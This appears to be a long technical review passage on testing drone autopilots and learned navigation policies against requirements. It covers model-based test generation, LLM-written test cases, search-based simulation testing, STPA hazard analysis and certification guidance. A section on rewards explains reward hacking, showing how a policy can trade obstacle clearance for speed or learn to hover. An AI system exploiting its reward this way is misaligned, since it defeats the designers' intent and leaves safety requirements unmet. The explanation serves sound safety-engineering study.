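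The students had chosen a two-battery design partly because a parametric diagram predicted 19.8 minutes of flight. Test flights showed that this prediction was several minutes too high. Because the prediction and the flight results were in the same model, the team could record the discrepancy as a fault in the calculation, but they gave it low priority and had not yet corrected it. Colombi and colleagues show that the records can be linked, but they did not measure whether the extensions saved time or helped the team find more faults.

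Alvarado, a test engineer at the US Air Force's operational test centre, has tried to measure such benefits. *Developing Model-Based Flight Test Scenarios* (Alvarado and Bradley, 2023) compares test scenarios from a SysML model with those in a conventional test plan. The system under test was a fictional handheld GPS receiver for rescuing downed aircrew, which the centre uses in training. It was not a drone and had no learned part. Alvarado and Bradley drew the rescue as an activity diagram with one main path and two alternatives, then listed the possible combinations of paths as test scenarios.

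The model produced about as many scenarios as the conventional plan. One person built the model in about four months, while several experts took about six months to complete the conventional plan. This is only weak evidence in the model's favour, because it compares building a model with completing a whole test plan, and the system's documents and a reference answer already existed when the model was built.

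The comparison also showed that the generated scenario lacked the steps for disabling the radio, which the aircrew must do if capture is imminent. The model contained a diagram of this procedure, but the main activity diagram didn't link to it. The person who built the model had worked from a designer's point of view, without input from testers. A generator would likewise miss the return requirement's exceptions if they were in a diagram that nothing else referred to.

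In *A Case Study-based Assessment of a Model-driven Testing Methodology*, Alvarado and Bradley (2024) asked how much of one test model engineers could reuse for another. They reported 25.5 per cent reuse between the GPS receiver and an airborne sensor platform, and 100 per cent between that platform and a similar one. All three systems were fictional or notional, and an element counted as reused even if someone had rewritten much of it.

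The two percentages are not comparable either, because Alvarado (2024), *Enhancing Flight Testing Leveraging Software Testing Techniques Implemented in Model-Based Systems Engineering*, calculates them differently. In the first pair, the sensor platform's model had five top-level test questions, three of them adapted from the GPS receiver. That is 60 per cent, but the paper counts the three adapted questions twice, dividing three by eight to get 37.5 per cent. It does not do this for the second pair. Counting the first pair the same way would raise its average from 25.5 to about 36 per cent.

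In the last of these studies, *Resource Implications and Benefits of Model-Based Acquisition Planning* (Alvarado, 2025), 21 testers at the centre assessed a draft test plan that software had generated from the sensor platform's model. They gave it an average usability score of 67 out of 100, where 68 is typical, and 19 of them would recommend it as a starting point. On average they expected it to save 42 per cent of the time needed to write a plan, although the most experienced testers expected only 30 per cent. Nobody timed the work to check these estimates. Seven testers found the section on measures unacceptable, and Alvarado concedes that correcting the draft might take more time than the draft saves.

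### Test cases written by language models

Large language models can attempt to turn the text of a requirement into a test case, the step that failed in both of Marley and Ji's tools. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (Folorunsho and Reza, 2026) reviews 26 studies of generating tests from ordinary language, published up to October 2025. In one study, Korraprolu and colleagues gave 25 requirements to six general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Gemini. On average, 97 per cent of the tests ran. They achieved 79 per cent decision coverage, which requires each decision to come out both true and false, but only 44 per cent MC/DC.

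These figures can differ so much because decision coverage needs very few tests. If the return transition requires both a low battery and a valid position estimate, one test with both conditions true and one with both false are enough for decision coverage. MC/DC also needs the two tests in which only one condition is true.

Results also varied widely between models. In a study at the Indian Space Research Organisation, Shakthi and colleagues generated test cases from ten satellite requirement documents. GPT-4 produced nine correct test cases, Gemini-Pro six, Llama-2-70B four and Mistral-7B two. Alagarsamy and colleagues measured fault finding more directly by inserting small errors into programs. Tests from their specially trained version of GPT-3.5 detected 18.9 per cent of these errors.

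All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Current models are much better at programming, so these scores probably underestimate what a tester could achieve today. Testers would still need to check the expected results, because a test that wrongly allows the autopilot 3 seconds to change modes will run without errors.

A language model's output can be easier to check if the model writes an intermediate model first. *LLMCFG-TGen* (2025) uses a language model to turn a use case, a step-by-step description of how someone uses a system, into a graph of its branches. Each path through the graph then becomes a test case. A tester can inspect the graph for missing branches, such as a low battery without a valid position estimate, before any tests exist. UMTG, an earlier system that Folorunsho and Reza also review, translates the steps of a use case into formal constraints and uses a solver to find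 the test data. In two automotive case studies, it translated 95 per cent of the steps correctly, and its tests covered every scenario that experts had designed and some important ones they had missed.

SysML would be a natural choice for the intermediate model, and because version 2 has a textual notation, a language model can write it directly. However, *Automated Semantic Fault Localization in SysML v2* (2026) reports that language models prompted to do this often produce plausible-looking but invalid text, for instance with version 1 syntax or nonexistent keywords. Some systems therefore pass the errors back to the language model for correction. According to *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), most evaluations have checked the grammar or the diagrams rather than whether engineers' production tools accept the result.

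Even a valid model can represent the requirement incorrectly, for instance with the condition "charge > 20" on the return transition, and the generated tests would contain the same mistake.

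## Testing drone autopilots against modelled requirements

The tools described so far fix a test's inputs before it starts. AITester (Sartaj, Muqeet and colleagues, 2024, *Automated System-level Testing of Unmanned Aerial Systems*) instead chooses each step during the flight, based on what the drone has just done. It is a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, that sends commands to a simulated drone to provoke behaviour outside the expected limits. In the main experiment, AITester tested ArduCopter, the part of ArduPilot that flies multicopters. ArduCopter is conventional software, so the tester was the only learned component.

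### A learning agent as the tester

AITester's oracle comes from a model of the autopilot's expected behaviour. An engineer draws the flight states and the commands that lead from one to another as a UML state machine, then adds constraints on measured quantities. The ArduCopter model had 12 states (such as takeoff, loitering and landing), 43 transitions and 48 constraints. One constraint limited the altitude to 300 metres in every state, and another required a ground speed between 0 and 10 knots during an ascent. While the drone flies, AITester checks the latest measurements against the constraints for the current state and counts each false constraint as a violation.

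The agent that picks the commands sees the current flight state and nine measurements: altitude, airspeed, ground speed, roll, pitch, yaw, heading, battery level and distance. Its possible actions are the commands in the state machine, such as "take off", "increase altitude" and "hold position". After each action it receives this reward:

r = 1 + m, if the state machine allows the action in the current state

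r = −1, if it does not

Here m is the number of constraints the action causes to fail. If the agent orders a descent and two constraints fail, it receives a reward of 3. If it orders the drone to loiter before takeoff, AITester withholds the command and the agent receives −1. The agent therefore learns to fly plausible missions that break as many constraints as possible.

Sartaj and colleagues trained the agent on 1,000 simulated flights. They then compared 100 of its flights with 100 in which a program chose commands at random. The agent's flights produced 34,228 violations and the random flights 12,574, but these totals include repeated failures of the same constraint. The agent broke 28 different constraints, 47 per cent more than the random program's 19. The gap was widest during descent, where the agent broke four constraints and the random program one. Descent also accounted for more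 than half of the agent's violations. The reward formula gives no bonus for breaking a constraint for the first time, which may be why the agent returned to the same state so often.

Sartaj and colleagues did not trace the causes of the 28 violations, so it is unclear how many point to faults in ArduCopter. Some may be harmless. In their example, a drone takes five seconds to reach the altitude range for a climb. The constraint is checked every half second, so the drone breaks it ten times, even though it may be climbing normally. The researchers also derived the constraints from ArduCopter's source code, so the oracle would reproduce any wrong limit in the code.

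A second experiment, on the cockpit display of a ground control station, gave clearer results. In one case, the airspeed indicator's needle pointed to 240 knots while the scale beside it read about 44. The agent broke all 30 constraints and an older model-based method broke 24, but both found the same four types of fault.

The return requirement would be difficult to test with AITester. Every event in the state machine has to be a command that the agent can send, which excludes timed events and changes in a measured value, such as the battery falling below 20 per cent. The agent also never sends a command that the state machine forbids, so its flights cannot show how the autopilot handles a badly timed command from a pilot.

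### Test conditions from accident reports

AITester varies the commands but leaves the choice of surroundings to the engineer. Agrawal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present a test platform called DroneReqValidator in *A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles*. They looked for relevant surroundings in six collections of drone incidents, including reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System and Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. Together the collections list more than 300 incidents, though some may appear more than once.

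The factors that contributed to the incidents fell into six groups: location and terrain, satellite positioning, communication, weather and light, human operation, and hardware. Each group became a requirement for the simulation platform. For example, the platform should simulate stationary obstacles because a drone hit a construction crane in Kent, and gusts at different altitudes because drones were blown off course. The requirements for the drone itself still come from its developer.

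To set up a test, the developer chooses the location, weather and time of day, then the number of drones, their sensors and their starting points. The mission comes from the developer's own flight software. The developer also selects safety properties that must hold throughout the flight, such as keeping a minimum distance between drones or staying out of listed no-fly zones. Monitors check these properties continuously during the simulation, which is how the clearance requirement must be checked.

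Agrawal and colleagues tried the platform on their own multi-drone system, which runs on PX4. Its drones used computer vision to search for people, but the reported violations concerned their flight paths. At an airbase, a monitor reported a violation when a drone crossed a temporary no-fly zone. At a beach, a drone passed the test in winds of about 23 miles per hour (10 metres per second) but failed at 30, when the wind carried it into the lake. The property it violated required drift of less than 10 per cent in any wind of 23 miles per hour or more, so a strong enough wind would make any drone fail. The written requirement was only that missions succeed in winds of 15 miles per hour, so the test found a limit of the drone but did not show that it failed this requirement.

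The platform can look for such limits automatically. Its fuzzer copies a scenario and raises the wind speed exponentially from copy to copy, up to a maximum that the developer sets. In a demonstration with a simulated drone flying circles at 6, 9 and 13 metres per second, the platform plotted how winds of 10 and 18 metres per second distorted the path.

Agrawal and colleagues included tests that they expected to fail, to check that the monitors would raise an alarm. The monitors did, but this is little evidence of how well the platform finds unknown faults. The prototype also could not yet simulate satellite failures, lost radio links or hardware faults, although all three appeared in the accident reports.

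### Repeating simulated failures with real drones

A simulated violation matters only if the real drone would behave the same way. *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS* (Agrawal, Zech and Vierhauser, 2024) proposes testing one requirement at four levels: component tests, full simulation, simulation connected to real flight hardware, and flight. In its example, a drone must complete its route in gusts of up to 23 miles per hour with less than 5 per cent deviation. The drone first flies the route in a simulator. Then the autopilot software moves to a real flight controller board, still connected to the simulator, and finally the drone flies outdoors. The same monitoring scripts should work at each of the last three levels, so the results can be compared.

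Wind is one reason the results of simulated and real tests might differ. Common simulators offer constant wind or statistical turbulence but do not calculate how air flows around buildings. A quadrotor that keeps 1 metre from a simulated wall might not do so in the gusts beside a real one. The paper proposes a way to measure such differences but does not report any measurements.

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) presents SaFUZZ, a tool that tests the mode changes AITester's agent cannot provoke. SaFUZZ waits until a simulated drone reaches a chosen state, then sends a command after a random delay. Its oracle is a decision tree that classifies each run as passed, failed or invalid. A run is invalid if the intended situation never arose. The system under test was Drone Response, search-and-rescue software that runs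 on top of PX4. Neither SaFUZZ nor the mode logic it tested contained a learned component.

Of 11,160 simulated tests, 77 failed. Chambers and colleagues reduced these to 11 distinct failures. Seven were faults in how Drone Response changed modes, one was a PX4 problem, and three were false alarms that arose because the decision tree did not account for PX4 treating certain modes as the same. Over 18 months, the developers had found only one of the eight real faults by their usual methods, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of flights.

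One fault depended on timing. If the pilot tried to take control in the first second of takeoff, the drone ignored the command in all 20 runs. It ignored commands given between one and five seconds in 65 per cent of runs, and always obeyed those given after five seconds. A test with a single fixed delay could easily have missed this fault.

Chambers and colleagues then tried to repeat six of the failures with a real six-rotor drone:

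| Failure in simulation | Result in flight |
|---|---|
| Landing command ignored while hovering | Repeated: the drone started to land, then flew to the next waypoint |
| Pilot's attempt to take control ignored during takeoff | Repeated |
| Rapid switching between landing and software control | Repeated: the pilot had to intervene to prevent a crash |
| Return command ignored during takeoff | Repeated |
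| Pilot's attempt to take control ignored after a geofence triggered a return | Not repeated |
| Pilot's attempt to take control ignored after a geofence warning | Not repeated |

A geofence is a virtual boundary that triggers a warning or an automatic response when the drone crosses it. Both simulated failures that did not recur in flight involved a geofence, so the simulator probably models geofences poorly. Four of the six failures did recur, which is fairly good agreement, but the researchers flew only tests that had failed in simulation. The flights could therefore expose false alarms but not faults that the simulator had missed. To estimate how many faults it missed, the researchers would also have had to fly tests that had passed.

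Chambers and colleagues classified the ignored return command as a missing requirement, because nobody had specified what should happen if a return is ordered during takeoff. They concluded that the drone should land. The return requirement has the same gap if the battery falls below 20 per cent just as the quadrotor leaves the ground.

*FlightDiffusion* (2025), which uses generated video to train drones, compares success rates instead of individual failures. Each of nine manoeuvres was flown 20 times in simulation and 20 times in reality. The average success rates were 62.8 and 61.7 per cent respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, similar averages can hide different failures, and the manoeuvres did not come from written requirements. *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (2025) recommends comparing intermediate values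 as well as final outcomes. For the clearance requirement, that would mean comparing the distance to the pillar throughout the flight.

### Searching for difficult surroundings

Search-based testing varies many conditions at once, instead of only the wind speed, and uses the result of each simulation to choose the next. *GARL* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to drones that land on a printed marker. A landing counts as a violation if the drone hits something or touches down more than 1.5 metres from the marker's centre.

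Before each flight, GARL uses a genetic algorithm to set the weather, the light, the marker's position, and the starting points and speeds of people, dogs and birds. The algorithm keeps and recombines settings that led to inaccurate or slow landings, and also favours settings unlike the others. During the flight, agents trained by reinforcement learning steer the people and animals. In training, whenever the marker was partly covered, an agent received a reward equal to the marker's full area divided by the area the drone could still see. Covering half the marker therefore earned 2 at every step, more than the one-time bonus of 1 for a collision.

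Liang and colleagues tested three landing systems. One detected the marker with conventional image processing. The other two used a neural network, and the more advanced one also had a conventional planner for avoiding obstacles. In these two cases, both GARL and the system under test contained a learned part. On a map of a basketball court, GARL caused violations in 71.5 per cent of landings with conventional detection, 31.0 per cent with neural detection, and 20.6 per cent with neural detection and the planner.

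They compared GARL with other ways of generating tests on the most advanced system, using 400 tests per run:

| Test generation | Violations on the court | Violations on a lawn |
|---|---|---|
| GARL | 20.6% | 17.1% |
| Trained agents, random surroundings | 14.2% | 13.5% |
| Genetic algorithm without trained agents | 14.3% | 9.2% |
| Random | 9.4% | 8.5% |

GARL found about twice as many violations as random testing. The improvement of up to 18.35 per cent that the paper reports is the difference in percentage points between GARL and the weakest method tested, which did worse than random testing. On the court map, GARL needed 42 tests to find ten violations, while random testing needed 205. Training the agents took an extra 12 hours, but one training run covered both maps.

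The violations fell into five types, and Liang and colleagues reproduced four with a real drone. The drone mistook a person in a black hoodie for the marker, and it lost sight of the marker when a branch partly covered it. Its depth camera failed to register a ball moving past, and its planner crashed when someone pushed a chair under the drone. In the last two tests, the drone hovered while the software only planned a landing, so they reproduced the cause of a possible accident but not a collision. They did not attempt the fifth type, collisions with stationary objects, because it was too dangerous.

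The UAV Testing Competition, which began in 2024, focuses on collisions with stationary objects. Entrants submit programs that place box-shaped obstacles in a 70 by 40 metre area to make a simulated drone fly too close to them. The system under test is PX4-Avoidance, a conventional obstacle-avoidance system that uses camera images. The score depends on how close the drone comes to the obstacles and how much the tests differ from one another. Entrants have used search methods including random mutation and Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible placements.

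In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) reduce the number of slow simulations that such a search needs. They ran 2,716 simulations with random pairs of obstacles and trained a small neural network to predict the drone's closest approach from the obstacles' sizes, positions and angles. The network can quickly assess large batches of new placements, and the simulator runs only the most promising. To reuse the network on another route, they shift and rotate one straight section of that route to match the section used in training.

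The tests selected by this method brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 42 per cent of cases, compared with about 10 per cent for random placements. At these rates, using the network saves seven to eight simulations per close approach, so it would have to find about 360 close approaches on new routes to save as many simulations as its training used. The predictions also transferred less well to routes with different flight-path characteristics. A drone that arrives at an obstacle faster, or out of a turn, may react differently to the same layout.

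Shrinah and colleagues use a 1.5-metre threshold for a hit, while the clearance requirement is 1 metre. A closest approach of 1.3 metres therefore counts as a hit but satisfies the requirement with 0.3 metres to spare. That margin is the run's robustness value, which a search can try to push below zero. Some obstacle layouts would also make a test unfair. A quadrotor 0.4 metres wide needs a gap of 2.4 metres to keep 1 metre clear on both sides. If the only way to the goal is narrower, the quadrotor should stop, and a test that requires it to reach the goal is wrong.

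### Replacing the autopilot with a neural controller

Much of this would still work if a neural policy steered the drone. The competition's obstacles, DroneReqValidator's monitors and GARL's search all depend on where the drone goes, not on how its software works. A tester could replace PX4-Avoidance with a learned navigation controller and keep the same obstacles and distance check. GARL provides some evidence for this, since it worked with both conventional and neural marker detection, but conventional software controlled the flight in all three of its landing systems.

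*A drone that learns to efficiently find non-uniformly distributed objects* (2025) tests a learned path planner more directly. The planner, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, guides a drone searching a field for weeds. The evaluation has six levels of realism. It starts in the training simulation, then adds the real positions of the weeds, then a prior map made from aerial photographs, then camera views cut from those photographs, and ends with real flights. If performance drops between two neighbouring levels, the newly added component is the first thing to check. This is especially useful for a neural policy, because an engineer cannot find the cause by reading its code.

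Search results for one policy may not apply to another. Shrinah and colleagues trained a network to predict how close PX4-Avoidance comes to an obstacle. A neural policy might pass the same obstacle on the other side, and retraining it could change its route again. After each change of policy, the tester would have to check the network's predictions against new simulations and perhaps collect new training data.

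The behaviour model is much harder to transfer. AITester needs a list of flight states with the commands and measurements expected in each. A neural navigation policy has no such states, and an engineer can't read limits from its weights as Sartaj and colleagues did from ArduCopter's code. The oracle for the policy therefore has to come from separately written requirements. The clearance requirement alone is not enough, because a quadrotor that hovers in front of the pillar until its battery runs low still satisfies it.

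## Deriving requirements for a learned drone navigation policy

To find requirements that a quadrotor that only hovers would fail, an engineer can start from unwanted outcomes, such as a crash or an undelivered package, and work back to the behaviour that could cause them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for doing this. *Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements for Small Drone Operations* (Plioutsias, Karanikas and Chatzimihailidou, 2017) uses STPA to derive requirements for a generic small drone, then compares them with what 19 popular models offered. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to a drone that a neural policy flies from takeoff to landing.

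### Working back from losses

STPA accounts for accidents in which no component has failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing-leg sensors produced false signals as the legs unfolded. The software treated these signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew the sensors did this, but the software's requirements did not include it.

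The analysis starts with losses, such as an injury, a destroyed drone or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. Flying 0.5 metres from a pillar is a hazard because a gust could turn it into a crash. Inverting the hazard gives a constraint, in this case a clearance requirement. A second kind of constraint specifies what the system must do if the hazard occurs anyway.

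Next, the engineer draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. For every command, the engineer then looks for unsafe control actions, the situations in which giving or withholding that command would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types. For the return command, they might look like this:

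| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The charge falls to 15 per cent and the quadrotor continues its mission |
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | The quadrotor has already landed and takes off again to return |
| The controller gives it too early or too late | The quadrotor turns back with too little charge to get home |
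| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The reading recovers to 21 per cent and the quadrotor resumes its mission |

The second and fourth rows correspond to gaps noted earlier in the return requirement, which has no exception for a landed vehicle and does not define the response to a brief dip in charge. The third row suggests that a fixed 20 per cent threshold may be wrong for a long flight. Finally, the engineer works out why each unsafe action might occur and writes requirements to prevent it.

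### Mission phases instead of a control structure

This procedure examines separate commands, but an end-to-end policy, which turns sensor readings directly into control commands, has no internal command such as "avoid the obstacle". Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore replace the control structure with the phases of the mission. They train the policy on the whole mission but test it on one phase at a time, while varying conditions such as wind and sensor noise. They use the results to limit where the drone may fly or to change the training, then repeat the analysis. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) had already surveyed 31 papers on adapting STPA to learned components in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*.

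The system under test was a simulated quadrotor, modelled on the Crazyflie, that delivered packages in a forest. Its policy was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning for 20 million steps. The tester had no learned components. The operating requirements were that the drone fly no faster than 15 metres per second, stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver packages within 0.5 metres of the target.

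Senczyszyn and colleagues identified three hazards: the drone comes too close to an obstacle, fails to reach its destination, or fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. A drone that hovers indefinitely would fall under the second. They wrote constraints only for the first hazard. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and if it comes closer, something must detect this and prevent a collision. Inverting the other two hazards into constraints, as Leveson and Thomas recommend, would have added at least two more.

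The mission had three phases: takeoff and open flight, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The published results concern only obstacle avoidance, for which the researchers listed four unsafe actions. The policy might not avoid an obstacle, might swerve when there is none, might react too late or might react too weakly. They then flew the drone past a single tree in increasing wind:

| Wind speed | Successful flights |
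|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The success rate was 90 per cent with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the policy reacting too strongly or too weakly. They conclude that the policy is safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, with obstacles like those in training.

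Their own results do not support this conclusion. Even with one tree and no wind, the drone broke the 0.25-metre limit on flights that counted as successes. They counted because success only required reaching the far side of the tree. Twenty flights are also too few to establish safety. Even if all 20 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

To improve the policy, the researchers added training at each wind level, 3 million steps at a time, and a penalty for coming too close to obstacles. The paper does not give the results. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, an earlier slide deck from the same team (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), reports that training with wind raised the success rate from 55 to 95 per cent, but gives no separation distances after retraining. The slides also state that the original policy kept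 the minimum separation in calm air, which contradicts the paper. The paper is probably correct, because it is newer and describes the flights in more detail.

RL-STPA is the safety analysis within this larger qualification process, which has seven steps:

1. Write the requirements.
2. Build the learning algorithm and the simulation.
3. Define the reward, the cost functions and the safety requirements.
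4. Train the policy.
5. Evaluate it.
6. Compare it with other candidates and approve one.
7. Integrate the chosen policy into the vehicle, where use will lead to new requirements.

A related framework, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), organises evidence from such steps into a written argument that a learned component is safe. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding with anything.

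### What makes a policy hard to specify

"Too late" and "too weakly" are not yet testable, because Senczyszyn and colleagues attach no numbers to them. Suppose a quadrotor 0.4 metres wide flies at 4 metres per second straight towards a pillar of radius 0.3 metres, which comes into view 3.4 metres away. The quadrotor reacts after 0.1 seconds and can accelerate at 4 metres per second squared in any direction. If it brakes, it travels 0.4 metres before reacting and another 2 metres while stopping, which leaves exactly 1 metre of clearance. If it keeps its forward speed and swerves, its clearance falls to about 0.7 metres. A 0.1-second reaction time therefore meets a 1-metre clearance requirement when the quadrotor brakes but not when it swerves.

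For this reason, requirements on a navigation policy usually describe the outcome of a flight instead of single actions. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes the same point about reinforcement learning in general, stating that testers can judge individual choices only at the end of the task, by how well the policy achieved its goal.

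The outcome also depends on conditions, such as wind, that the requirement has to limit. Senczyszyn and colleagues took their wind limit from the policy's own results. Such a limit helps an operator decide whether to fly, but it cannot show that the policy is good enough, because a worse policy would have received a lower limit. If winds at the delivery site often reach 9 metres per second, the requirement should include them, and this policy would fail it. The method's list of conditions also includes sensor noise, delayed readings, fog, moving obstacles and the loss of up to half the field of view, but none of these appear in the published results.

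Requirements on what the policy senses are even harder to write. Suppose the policy receives a depth map, an image in which each pixel holds a distance. An engineer might require the drone to slow down or turn whenever a pixel reads less than 3.4 metres. The ground would trigger this rule during every landing, a single faulty pixel could also trigger it, and a thin wire might not appear in the depth map at all. Engineers also can't list the correct response to every image, because there are too many possible images. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) calculates that the number of possible colour images of 256 by 256 pixels has more than 473,000 digits.

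In a simulation, the tester can write the requirement in terms of the true positions of the drone and the obstacles rather than the image. Signal temporal logic can express such a requirement exactly. But passing a test still doesn't show what in the image the policy responded to. Ellis and colleagues describe an agent that seems to have learned to reach a goal square but has only learned to go to green squares. It would pass every test in which the goal is green.

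### The reward as a specification

Engineers have to write a reward before they can train a policy, so it might seem to be a ready-made specification. Suppose a reward gives 50 points for reaching the goal and deducts 2 points per second of flight. For each second that the drone spends less than 1 metre from an obstacle, it also deducts w × (1 − d) points, where d is the distance in metres and w is a weight that the engineer chooses. With w = 5, this is the formula that Senczyszyn and colleagues used to score obstacle avoidance, applied to a 1-metre limit. Three invented routes past some trees would then score as follows:

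| Route | Flight time | Clearance violation | Reward with w = 5 | Reward with w = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the trees | 12 s | None | 26 | 26 |
| Between the trees | 8 s | 1 s at 0.6 m | 32 | 24 |
| Close beside the trees | 10 s | 1 s at 0.9 m | 29.5 | 27.5 |

Only the first route meets the clearance requirement, but with w = 5 it scores lowest. The route between the trees saves 4 seconds, worth 8 points, and loses only 2 for the violation. Raising w to 25 makes that route the worst of the three, but the policy still gains by passing at 0.9 metres. The safe route scores highest only when w exceeds 40, and even then a route that breaks the limit by a few centimetres could score higher.

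An extremely large penalty causes a different problem. Suppose each violation deducts 1,000 points and a half-trained policy commits one on every fifth flight. The policy then loses an average of 200 points per flight to violations, but would lose only 30 by hovering for a whole 15-second episode, so it may learn to hover.

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The Department of Defense compares it to an office that rewards workers for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy forms. Training a policy on a reward does not guarantee that it will meet its requirements. Senczyszyn and colleagues included basic safety constraints in their training reward, yet their policy flew too close to the tree.

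The best argument for using the reward as the specification assumes a different formula, which gives the policy one point if it reaches the goal without a violation and zero otherwise. Without discounting, the expected reward equals the probability that a flight meets both requirements, so the policy cannot trade clearance for speed.

Reward machines extend this idea to requirements about the order of events. *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a reward machine as a state machine in which each transition has a reward, so engineers can tie rewards to mission objectives. For the return requirement, the machine could enter a "low battery" state when the charge falls below 20 per cent and give a point only if return mode follows within 2 seconds. An engineer could then derive the training reward and the tests from the same SysML state machine.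 Another option is constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises the reward while keeping a separate measure, such as the average number of violations per flight, below a limit.

These methods can bring the reward much closer to the requirement, but engineers still need the requirement to decide what failure rate is acceptable. For example, an average of 0.95 on an all-or-nothing reward means that one flight in 20 fails. Such a reward is also hard to learn from, because an untrained policy almost never earns it. Engineers therefore often add rewards for partial progress, which bring back the trade-off unless they are chosen carefully.

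A tester who uses the reward as the oracle will also repeat the reward's errors. If the reward and the test both measure distance with a laser scanner that misses thin branches, the policy can learn to fly through them and still pass. It is safer to derive the reward from the requirement, then test the policy against the requirement with independent measurements.

### Code coverage and neuron coverage

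The main guidance for conventional aircraft software is RTCA's DO-178C. Developers must trace the software's behaviour to documented requirements and test each requirement, as Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that these tests execute. DO-178C calls for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) where a failure could be catastrophic, decision coverage at the next level down, and only statement coverage, which requires every statement to run, at the level below that. If no test executes a piece of code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose.

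This check does not work for a neural network. The code that runs the network is typically a short loop that multiplies numbers by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative sums with zero. Processing a single sensor reading can execute every line, and if some sums are positive and others negative, it also covers both outcomes of the only decision. The policy's behaviour depends on the weights, which code coverage does not measure, so a policy trained to hit pillars would achieve the same coverage as one trained to avoid them.

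Researchers have proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that become active in at least one test, as a substitute. Ellis and colleagues cite later studies that found it insufficient. One weakness is that it counts neurons separately, although they act in combination. A few tests might activate all 64 neurons of a small network, but those neurons have up to 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) patterns of activity, and the policy may respond differently in each.

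### European and US guidance

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) notes that deriving detailed requirements from general ones, as engineers do for conventional systems, may not fully describe learned behaviour. EASA therefore also wants evidence about the training data, the learning process and the conditions in which the system will operate.

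EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace, they cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning for later. In June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper that does address reinforcement learning, as well as systems that operate with little or no human intervention, but a concept paper is guidance, not a rule. Public comments on the specifications closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had yet to publish its responses. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation.

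The EU's AI Act adds few direct requirements for now. Its obligations for high-risk AI in the safety components of products apply only from August 2028, and it leaves civil aviation mostly to aviation law, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). SAE International and EUROCAE began developing a joint industry standard in 2019, but planned to cover only supervised learning in the first edition. Developers of a learned navigation policy can therefore consult draft guidance, but don't yet have a finished European rule to certify it against.

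Davies and Sagoo (2025), in *Towards Verification of Learning-Based UAS Trajectory Generation in Uncertain Environments*, likewise point to the lack of formal verification standards. They propose training a drone's policy in gradually harder surroundings so that engineers can check its behaviour under controlled conditions as it learns. Senczyszyn and colleagues added wind levels in a similar pattern, but to make the policy more robust.

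The US defence guidebook offers more practical advice on requirements, although it leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions. It considers the use of AI a design choice that does not belong in a capability requirement. The clearance requirement follows this advice, since it applies equally to a neural policy and to conventional software. The guidebook also warns against comparisons such as "maneuvers as well as a legacy system", because they do not specify whether the new system must match the old one on average or at its best. It adds that a requirement must be affordable to test as well as testable in principle.

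Where no oracle exists, the Department of Defense suggests metamorphic testing, which checks how the output changes when the tester alters the input in a known way. For instance, moving a tree that is far behind the drone should not change its route. Such rules need care, because even one that seems reasonable can lead to a collision. An example is the rule that a mirror image of the scene should produce a mirror-image turn. If a pillar stands exactly in the middle of a symmetrical scene, the mirror image is the same scene, so a policy without memory or randomness could obey the rule only by turning neither left nor right. It would then hit the pillar unless it stopped or changed altitude.

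Ellis and colleagues sort techniques like these by the project stage where they help. Safer learning methods and formal proofs help mainly during development, automatic test generation and coverage measures mainly during the customer's evaluation, and monitoring mainly during operation. Their mapping covers systems with separate modules for perception and planning, because engineers can write requirements for each module. It deliberately leaves out end-to-end policies like the one from Senczyszyn and colleagues.

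The Department of Defense also advises testers to assess average and worst-case performance separately. Standard statistical test plans cover selected conditions and assume performance changes smoothly between them. A learned policy might pass a pillar safely in winds of 4 and 6 metres per second but hit it at 5. The guidebook recommends search-based testing to find such cases.

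## Searching for violations of temporal logic requirements

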